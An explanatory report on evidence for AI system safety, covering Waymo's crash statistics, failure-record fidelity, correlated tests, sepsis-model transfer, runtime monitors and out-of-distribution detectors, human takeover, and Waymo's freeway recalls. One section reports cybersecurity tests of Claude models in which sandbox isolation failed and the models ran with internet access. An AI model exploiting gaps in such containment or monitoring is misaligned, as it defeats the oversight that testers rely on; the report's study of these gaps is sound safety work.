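In their 2019 study of Waymo's test cars, Zhao and colleagues could not know in advance which of these models would best forecast handovers to the human driver, so they scored each model on its past forecasts. If a model repeatedly gives a distance within which the next handover has a 50% chance of happening, about half of the handovers should come within the distance given. The researchers also compared how much probability each model had given to the actual distances between handovers. After about the 400th handover, four of the models, corrected for their past bias, were about equally accurate, while a more optimistic one did worse.

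Handovers are a poor measure of safety, though. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. Handovers would then become rarer even if the car were no safer. The data were also imprecise, because Waymo reported monthly totals and the researchers had to place the handovers at random within each month.

The forecasts also assume that the next update will continue the trend of earlier ones. If it doesn't, a rise in serious failures could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an update raises the rate of these failures from one per 10 million miles to one per million. A test fleet driving 100,000 miles a month would take ten months on average to have its first such failure, and might have received several more updates by then.

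### What a coarse failure record leaves out

Even when nothing changes, the record may lack details that the assessor needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad study records that count failures without distinguishing between types. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss).

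If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, what happens next usually shows whether that was right. If it makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so analysts have to simulate what the car and other road users would have done if the monitor had not intervened.

Let P be the probability of a false alarm on each check and Q the probability of a miss. The assessor wants to claim that P + Q is below some bound. If n checks produce a false alarms and b misses in a particular order, the probability of that record is

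Pᵃ · Qᵇ · (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If the assessor knows only that there were k failures, the formula becomes

(P + Q)ᵏ · (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The missing detail doesn't matter if there have been no failures, because the two formulas are then identical, but after even one failure they can lead to very different conclusions.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a good monitor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks and misses a danger once in 10 million, while a bad monitor makes each mistake once in 2,000 checks. The bad monitor is then about 10 times as likely as the good one to fail in either way, but 5,000 times as likely to miss a danger. If an assessor was 90% confident that the monitor was good, learning only that it had failed would lower that confidence to 47%, while learning that it had missed a danger would lower it to 0.2%.

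An assessor who uses CBI to be cautious can make the same mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that CBI is conservative only relative to the data and statistical model the assessor gives it. If the assessor doesn't specify what kind of failures occurred, the calculation can't account for the possibility that the monitor made a mistake that a good monitor would almost never make.

In the main example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion checks. The monitor then completes about 900 billion checks without a failure, which supports a certain bound with 95% confidence, before failing once. If the record omits the type of failure, CBI requires roughly 10 billion more checks without a failure to restore 95% confidence in that bound. If the record includes the type, CBI requires about 10 trillion. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each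 making ten checks a second, would need about 28 hours in the first case and more than three years in the second.

The larger figure depends on the assessor being certain that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ checks. If the assessor can justify such a limit only for the two types combined, confidence falls to zero after one failure and never recovers. This is because a good monitor might never fail in that way, and if so, one such failure would show that the monitor is not good.

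Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest. For example, two unspecified failures could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. For any given prior, the confidence from a record that doesn't specify the types of failure is a weighted average of the confidences for these combinations, so using the lowest is safe. The lowest may be zero, in which case the developer has to find out which types of failure occurred.

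The study uses illustrative target rates and assumes that analysts label failures correctly. Its results apply only until the software or its surroundings change significantly. A developer that needed three years of failure-free operation to recover from one failure would almost certainly update the software before then.

### When a long clean run proves little

These calculations also treat each test as independent of the one before. In practice, the conditions that make one test easy often make the next one easy too. A car that drives through a month of dry weather may have no accidents because the road is never slippery. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can't be completely certain of such modelling assumptions and should include their doubts in the calculation.

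*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for correlation between tests by adding a second unknown to the overall failure probability x. This is λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the tests are independent, λ equals x. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts with longer clean runs between them. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands overall has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

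In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim at most once in 10,000. Suppose that the assessor also sees a 5% chance that failures come in bursts. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, confidence in the claim changes like this:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt about independence |
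|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence eventually falls as tests without a failure accumulate, because the record becomes implausibly good. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about three times in 300,000 tests. If it never fails, the assessor has to consider other explanations, such as tests that are too easy or a judge who overlooks failures.

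A much smaller doubt can have a large effect. In another calculation, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that it fails less than about once in 21,000 demands. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound weakens to one failure in 10 demands.

A record with no failures still supports confidence in a system if the system might have no faults at all, because that would explain any number of successes. Salako and Zhao consider a complete absence of faults plausible for a simple nuclear protection system, but not for driverless cars that rely on machine learning. A few failures can also help in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that every test must have the same result and so make later successes stronger evidence. But each failure greatly increases the testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it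 further.

### Clinical models in new hospitals

Many hospitals use the same commercial models on different patients, so medicine provides field evidence of what happens when a system's surroundings change. Epic, an American supplier of health-record software, sells a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually measure such a model by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

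The first version of Epic's sepsis model applied the same fixed formula everywhere. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across several outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

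Other Epic models had problems similar to the sepsis model's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies of five Epic models, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments. The models performed worse than Epic had reported, and their performance varied greatly from place to place.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on local data, so each site can have its own model. The results since then are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports performance scores between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. The lowest is about as good as the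 best outside result for the first version. The comparison is rough, because studies define sepsis differently and some count only each patient's highest risk score.

This is good evidence that a model can perform well in several places if its developer adapts it to each. But after local training, hospitals no longer share one model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the version at another. The four-system study still found large differences between institutions and recommends that each hospital do its own validation.

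Most of the model's alarms were also false, even though it ranked patients well. The share of false alarms depends partly on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, about 30% of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where only 2% do, 14% are correct, so staff have much more reason to ignore the model, even though the model and its ranking score are the same.

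These studies mostly compare hospitals, so they provide little evidence of how one model's performance changes over time at one hospital. To find out, a hospital has to keep measuring, which can be slow. Suppose it treats 500 patients with sepsis a year and its model normally catches 80% of them. After a month, it has about 42 cases, and chance alone could move the measured figure by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to 4 points takes about 400 cases, or nearly ten months. If the hospital retrains the model every six months, it will never collect that many cases from a single version.

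## Whether the limits hold in use

Operating limits make an AI system's failure rate matter less, but only while the limits work. Many of these limits depend on a runtime monitor to detect problems, rather than on a simple part like a steel stop on a valve. Monitors miss some problems, so a developer who relies on one has to predict how often it will do so.

### How a monitor's misses combine with the AI's failures

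Suppose an AI fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures. The combined failure rate is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

As with any separate protection, multiplying the rates works only if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of this AI's failures, not just 1 in 100 dangerous situations in general. If low sun dazzles both the AI's and the monitor's cameras, the monitor might miss 30 in 100 of the AI's failures. The combined rate is then 3 in 10,000, or 30 times worse. Engineers call it common-cause failure when two supposedly separate protections fail for the same reason.

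Measuring the right miss rate takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 of the AI's failures, an assessor needs to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the AI fails once per 1,000 demands, that takes about 300,000 demands. Testing the AI and monitor together against a limit of one undetected failure per 100,000 demands takes about as many, so measuring the monitor separately saves no testing. The developer can save time by causing failures deliberately, for example by adding fog to images, but the result applies to real use only if real failures are as easy to catch.

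The other drawback is false alarms. If the monitor also raises an alarm on 5% of the demands that the AI handles correctly, 100,000 demands will produce 99 genuine alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones. Only about 1 alarm in 50 will be genuine, and a machine that stops at every alarm will stop about once every 20 demands.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Ideally, an out-of-distribution detector would flag every input unlike the AI's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes such detectors as crucial for judging whether new inputs are similar enough to the training data. A reliable detector would solve much of the problem of distribution shift, because the system could hand over control whenever its test results no longer applied.

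Many detectors examine the AI's own response to an input. Some measure how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the network is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what separates them, so it may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. It may also be unsure how to label a poor photograph of an ordinary dog, even though such dogs are familiar from its training.

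Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector could pick out dogs as unfamiliar. Given one dog and one familiar image, the detector rated the dog as less familiar only about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In other experiments, they improved a popular detector by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the features that worked best for detecting one particular collection of unfamiliar images, but the same features made it worse on other collections. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which kinds of unfamiliar input the system would encounter. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

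In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a particularly difficult test from mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found 655 images of things that belong to none of the categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish mislabelled as an electric ray. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. The table gives the results for one strong image classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each collection.

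| Unfamiliar images | Share that the best detector missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection that its makers checked image by image | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, another checked collection | 18.8% |
| The 655 mislabelled images | 65.0% |

The best method of any kind still missed about 51% of the 655 images. It compared each image with a list, generated by a language model, of things closely related to the 1,000 categories but outside them. When the researchers put the correct names on the list, the miss rate fell to 6%. The detector could therefore recognise most of these objects if their names were listed, but engineers can list only the hazards they foresee.

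These images were hard by design, since the people who checked the original collection had missed every one of them. More than half show a close relative of the labelled category, such as a different breed of dog, and such a mistake would rarely matter to safety. The 65% miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would do in a car or a power station. The wide range of miss rates, from 1% to 65% depending on what was unfamiliar, matters more because it means a developer can't use a benchmark score in a safety case without knowing what the system will encounter. The developer also can't just choose the detector that did best elsewhere, because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best one changes from one domain to another.

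A less ambitious approach is to predict how well a model will perform on a whole set of shifted data, without judging each input. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificially corrupted images, but none worked for every kind of complex real-world shift.

### Catching the AI's mistakes

An AI can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so two studies from 2026 measured how many of an AI's mistakes its monitors caught.

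Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that it had not seen in training, and by a strict standard it was wrong on 20.2% of them. They gave it three monitors:

- One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain.
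- One compared the image's brightness, saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images.
- One compared values inside the network with those that had accompanied correct answers.

With all three in place, wrong answers got through on 10.5% of images, about half as many as before. But the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of images. They rejected 40.8% of images in total, and the network was still wrong on about 18% of those they accepted. On these ordinary images, the monitors did only slightly better than chance, since rejecting the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 12% of all images.

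The monitors did much better on some damaged images and worse on others. With a medium amount of random noise, the monitor of image properties stopped every wrong answer because it rejected every image. That is acceptable if noise is rare and the pilot can land without the system. In medium fog, it caught about three quarters of the wrong answers and rejected about 79% of the correct ones. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor let through 85% of those mistakes, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measured.

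Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate how different kinds can work together, so better monitors may be possible. They conclude that the system would reject too many good answers to be suitable for safety-critical use.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when an object detector would overlook a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two don't match. The researchers set it to reject 5% of the images that the detector handled correctly. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people without the monitor and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

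In rain, snow and fog, when a driver would most want the monitor's help, it reduced the share of missed people by only 15.6%. Zimmermann and colleagues had kept the alarm threshold from the ordinary photographs, as a developer would have to in unforeseen conditions. They also tried standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which hardly helped on ordinary photographs. This makes sense, because a person half hidden behind a parked car is easy to miss but not unusual.

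Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator advises against relying heavily on monitors to catch errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. Such a monitor learns what is familiar from the training data, so it inherits many of the AI's assurance problems. Adelard also warns that an AI's "confidence" score is at best an approximation and should not be treated as a probability or used in a reliability calculation. It recommends making the AI itself more robust and working out in advance what would happen if an unfamiliar input went unnoticed.

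The experiments support this advice. These detectors can remove some errors, so they are worth having as an extra layer. But their miss rates vary so much with conditions that a developer could not justify using a fixed figure, such as 1 in 100, in the calculation for the whole system.

### Guards that have to perceive the world

The monitors that Nesti and colleagues built could measure a pendulum's angle or the distance to a wall directly, but a car's monitor often needs data on what is on the road, which is harder to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that such a monitor needs. A domain model describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking, and engineers can write it from physics. A local model describes what is currently nearby, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. An ordinary navigation system can supply the local model for a drone that must stay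 inside a block of airspace, but a car in traffic usually needs machine learning to recognise other road users.

A guard that uses the main AI's model of its surroundings is open to common-cause failure. If the AI overlooks a pedestrian, the guard can't protect that person. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several proposed safety systems for driverless cars, which check the car's planned actions carefully but rely on the main system's model of the road without checking it.

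The guard could instead use a simple radar and an emergency brake, with no machine learning. Engineers can assure that kind of guard, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted American road accidents into 37 categories, many of which don't involve hitting something in front. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association, in which existing automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A crude guard can also interfere with the main system, for example by braking hard for an empty cardboard box that the main system would correctly have driven over.

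Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reasonable reply. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to identify how the danger arose. It would still have to choose the right response every time, and a guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently.

Some guards avoid the problem because they check a proposal before anyone acts on it. For example, if an AI designs a machine part, conventional software can calculate whether the part is strong enough. Adelard points out that such an AI may be acceptable even if most of its designs fail, provided the check reliably finds a good one.

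A guard that uses machine learning to perceive the road has no such check, so the strict requirement still applies, but to the guard instead of the main AI.

### Using different sensors and models

A developer can try to reduce shared failures by giving the guard different sensors from the main system, or a model with a different design and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such combinations are generally more reliable than a single system, but it is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular combination is. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. Confirming independence is infeasible when the combined rate is very low, because it would take about as many tests as measuring that rate directly.

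There is also little reason to expect systems to fail independently, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If half of a camera model's misses involve people in glare so strong that no camera model would see them, adding more camera models can't remove that half. Radar might help a great deal because glare doesn't affect it, but it has weaknesses of its own.

The system also has to combine data from different sensors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car had cameras, radar and lidar, and the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar's classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". The software that combined the sensor data kept switching between these classifications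 and never determined where she was going. Engineers now have better methods of combining sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure those methods.

Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that compares the outputs of different perception models and flags inconsistencies. The monitor did this successfully in a first, qualitative evaluation, which produced no miss rate. Such a comparison also can't reveal a pedestrian whom every model overlooks.

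Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a role for diversity that needs much weaker evidence. A nuclear power station usually has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in if the plant drifts towards its limits, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to a very high standard. The limitation system mainly spares the operator frequent, expensive shutdowns. A second AI could do the same job in a car, by changing lanes early so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. If it fails in the same situations as the main AI, the car will still brake, but it will brake hard more often than its makers hoped. This works only for hazards that the simple emergency braking system can detect and handle.

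### People as the fallback

Adelard expects that when a monitor finds a problem in an AI system, a person will usually have to take over, because people tend to use AI for tasks that no conventional controller can do. A human supervisor, like any other fallback, takes time to respond and sometimes misses things.

The delay can be long because the person has several things to do. In Adelard's account of error handling, the operator first suspects that something is wrong, then has to confirm the error, tell someone else if they can't deal with it themselves, and stop it from causing more harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its driver needs 5 seconds to understand an alarm and respond. The car covers 150 metres in that time, so the monitor has to detect the danger at least 150 metres sooner than it would for an automatic brake. If some drivers need 15 seconds, the distance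 is 450 metres. A safety case has to allow for the slow drivers, so an average takeover time isn't enough.

People also miss errors. Adelard notes that a wrong answer may be too plausible to raise suspicion. Operators may also trust a system too much because it did well on easy cases, or because it used to be reliable and they haven't noticed that conditions have changed. Companies can make this worse if they introduce AI to employ less skilled staff, who are less likely to recognise a mistake. Asking the AI to explain itself helps only if the explanation is correct, and Adelard doesn't think current systems can give a meaningful one.

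False alarms, by contrast, make operators less likely to respond. With the monitor described earlier, only 1 alarm in 50 was genuine, so an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore such a system even when the alarm is real.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' work on ImageNet offers some evidence of how well people check an AI's training and test data. An earlier project used experts and language models to review all 50,000 validation images, and marked 474 as showing nothing from the 1,000 categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues had at least two people re-examine each of the 474 with more evidence, and found 197 (42%) did contain something from one of the categories. These images were among the hardest in the collection, and choosing between 1,000 categories is a different task from watching over a machine. Even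 so, a developer can't assume an expert check has a low error rate without measuring it.

To claim that a supervisor catches 99 in 100 of an AI's failures, an assessor needs to see the supervisor catch about 300 failures, the same number as for an automatic monitor. If real failures are too rare, the assessor would have to plant artificial ones. But a supervisor who meets a planted failure every hour will probably stay more alert than one who waits months for a real one.

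### Isolation that was not in place

Someone has to check that limits on software hold, even though they can look easier to enforce than limits on a car because a computer either has an internet connection or doesn't. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the mistake in a test environment run by another organisation. It distinguishes these tests from one by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave the model internet access.

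The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal in such tests. Removing those safeguards is reasonable if the test really is isolated, but safety then depends on the isolation, and a single wrong setting can leave very little protection. The design included a boundary, so an assessor who reviewed only the design would have given the tests credit for it.

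The search for past incidents was also imperfect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases that the company found by reviewing records of its tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an automated search of 141,000 records missed a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

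A missing boundary of this kind is much easier to detect in advance than an overlooked pedestrian. A short conventional program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it succeeded. It would need to run before every test, because a change to the network settings can undo the isolation. Engineers could assure that program without knowing anything about the model.

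## Driverless cars as a test of both approaches

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and depend on AI to perceive the road, so they are a harder test of prediction and constraint than a cooling valve or a drone in empty airspace. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricts its cars to certain cities, roads and weather. Within those limits, the cars have driven far enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Waymo has widened the limits since late 2025, which gives some evidence of how well the cars' driving record carries over to new conditions.

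### The driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
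|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and are calculated as if the human rates were exact. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three, but even at its pessimistic end, Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate.

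The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, still about half the 169 expected for human drivers, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

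### How the human benchmark is matched

Companies and human drivers report crashes differently. For most of this period, a federal order required companies to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. Federal researchers estimate that human drivers don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for the missing 32%. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

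To compare its cars with human drivers in the same places, Waymo uses crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done equally well, but counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles for the humans would make it look twice as dangerous. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both groups.

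### What independent analysts found

Waymo's staff produced these comparisons and published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

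The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard. Its rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

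The two benchmarks differ most for San Francisco. Waymo puts its rate of injury crashes there at 90% below the human rate, while the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76%. For all reportable crashes, they found a reduction of only 35%. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in the city is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported injuries explains part of this gap, and Waymo's weighting towards dense streets probably explains much of the rest, although the years and boundaries also differ. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate on either benchmark, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco is much less certain than the confidence intervals imply.

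Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because in nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes nobody was inside its car to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all operators. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers injured someone. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes that injure someone. So empty seats may exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they can't account for most of it.

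A less obvious problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. Three people read the descriptions for the IIHS study and may have been harder to mislead, but they also depended on what the operators chose to write.

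Streetsblog objects that the average human driver is too low a standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

### Which claims the mileage supports

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles of supervised driving was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rates of minor crashes. Waymo has now driven enough to compare serious crashes too. Human drivers in its cities have about one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, so by the standard formula a fleet must drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. Waymo has had three such crashes in nearly 20 times that distance. This is strong evidence that its cars have been in far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, on these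 streets and in these years.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. The 275 million death-free miles that RAND calculated in 2016 are close to Waymo's total, but that figure uses the death rate for all American roads. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, RAND's formula requires only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half of what Waymo has driven.

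Whether Waymo meets this lower requirement depends on how many of its three serious crashes were fatal, because the category combines serious injuries with deaths. If none were fatal, its fatal crash rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the upper limit is about 30% above the human rate. Waymo also leaves possible serious crashes out of the count until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise.

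The IIHS data contain no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average over the same 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

It would take much longer to support the stronger claim that Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is a tenth of the human rate. That would require nearly 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and the fleet now drives about 50 million a quarter. At that rate, driving 1.4 billion miles would take almost seven years, and the software would change many times before then. The existing record already combines many releases because, according to Waymo, splitting it up would leave too little data for each.

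For other evidence about deaths, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what the company's software would have done. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the usual kinds, since the software doesn't drink or speed, but the simulations provide no evidence about crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

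### The move to freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo's earlier safety record didn't apply to these rides, because the figures for both robotaxis and human drivers came from other roads. Freeways have no junctions or crossing pedestrians, but mistakes happen at much higher speeds.

The trouble came from roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, gives the sequence:

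- On 11 April 2026, one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. On 19 April, five more did so.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding some other hazard.
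- Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

The fix didn't last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, which for now makes freeway trips impossible.

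Twelve of the 13 dated incidents in April and May happened on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones, so failures come in bursts, and the weeks without failures between them are weak evidence that the cars are safe.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so a record based on crashes would list them all as successes. Yet a car travelling at speed among construction workers could kill several people. Entries into closed lanes are a more useful warning in this case because they happen often enough to be counted before anyone gets hurt.

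### New weather, cities and vehicles

Floods caused a similar problem. NHTSA (2026) describes a defect that could make a Waymo car on a faster road slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. By 20 April, according to a later NHTSA notice, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. A month later, Waymo stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, a decision SFist (2026) links partly to cars driving into flooded areas. The narrower limits were evidently not enough. A company can stop its cars whenever a storm is forecast, but if it lets them drive in moderate rain, each car has to recognise which puddles are too deep.

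By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the latest city added to its comparisons with human drivers. It had about 7 injury crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 56, so the improvement clearly carried over to Atlanta. Its record of no serious crashes is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. Small samples can also make Waymo look worse in a new city. The IIHS study put its crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

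Waymo's comparisons cover five places, but the Miami Herald reports that the company operates in ten major cities. All five get little or no snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

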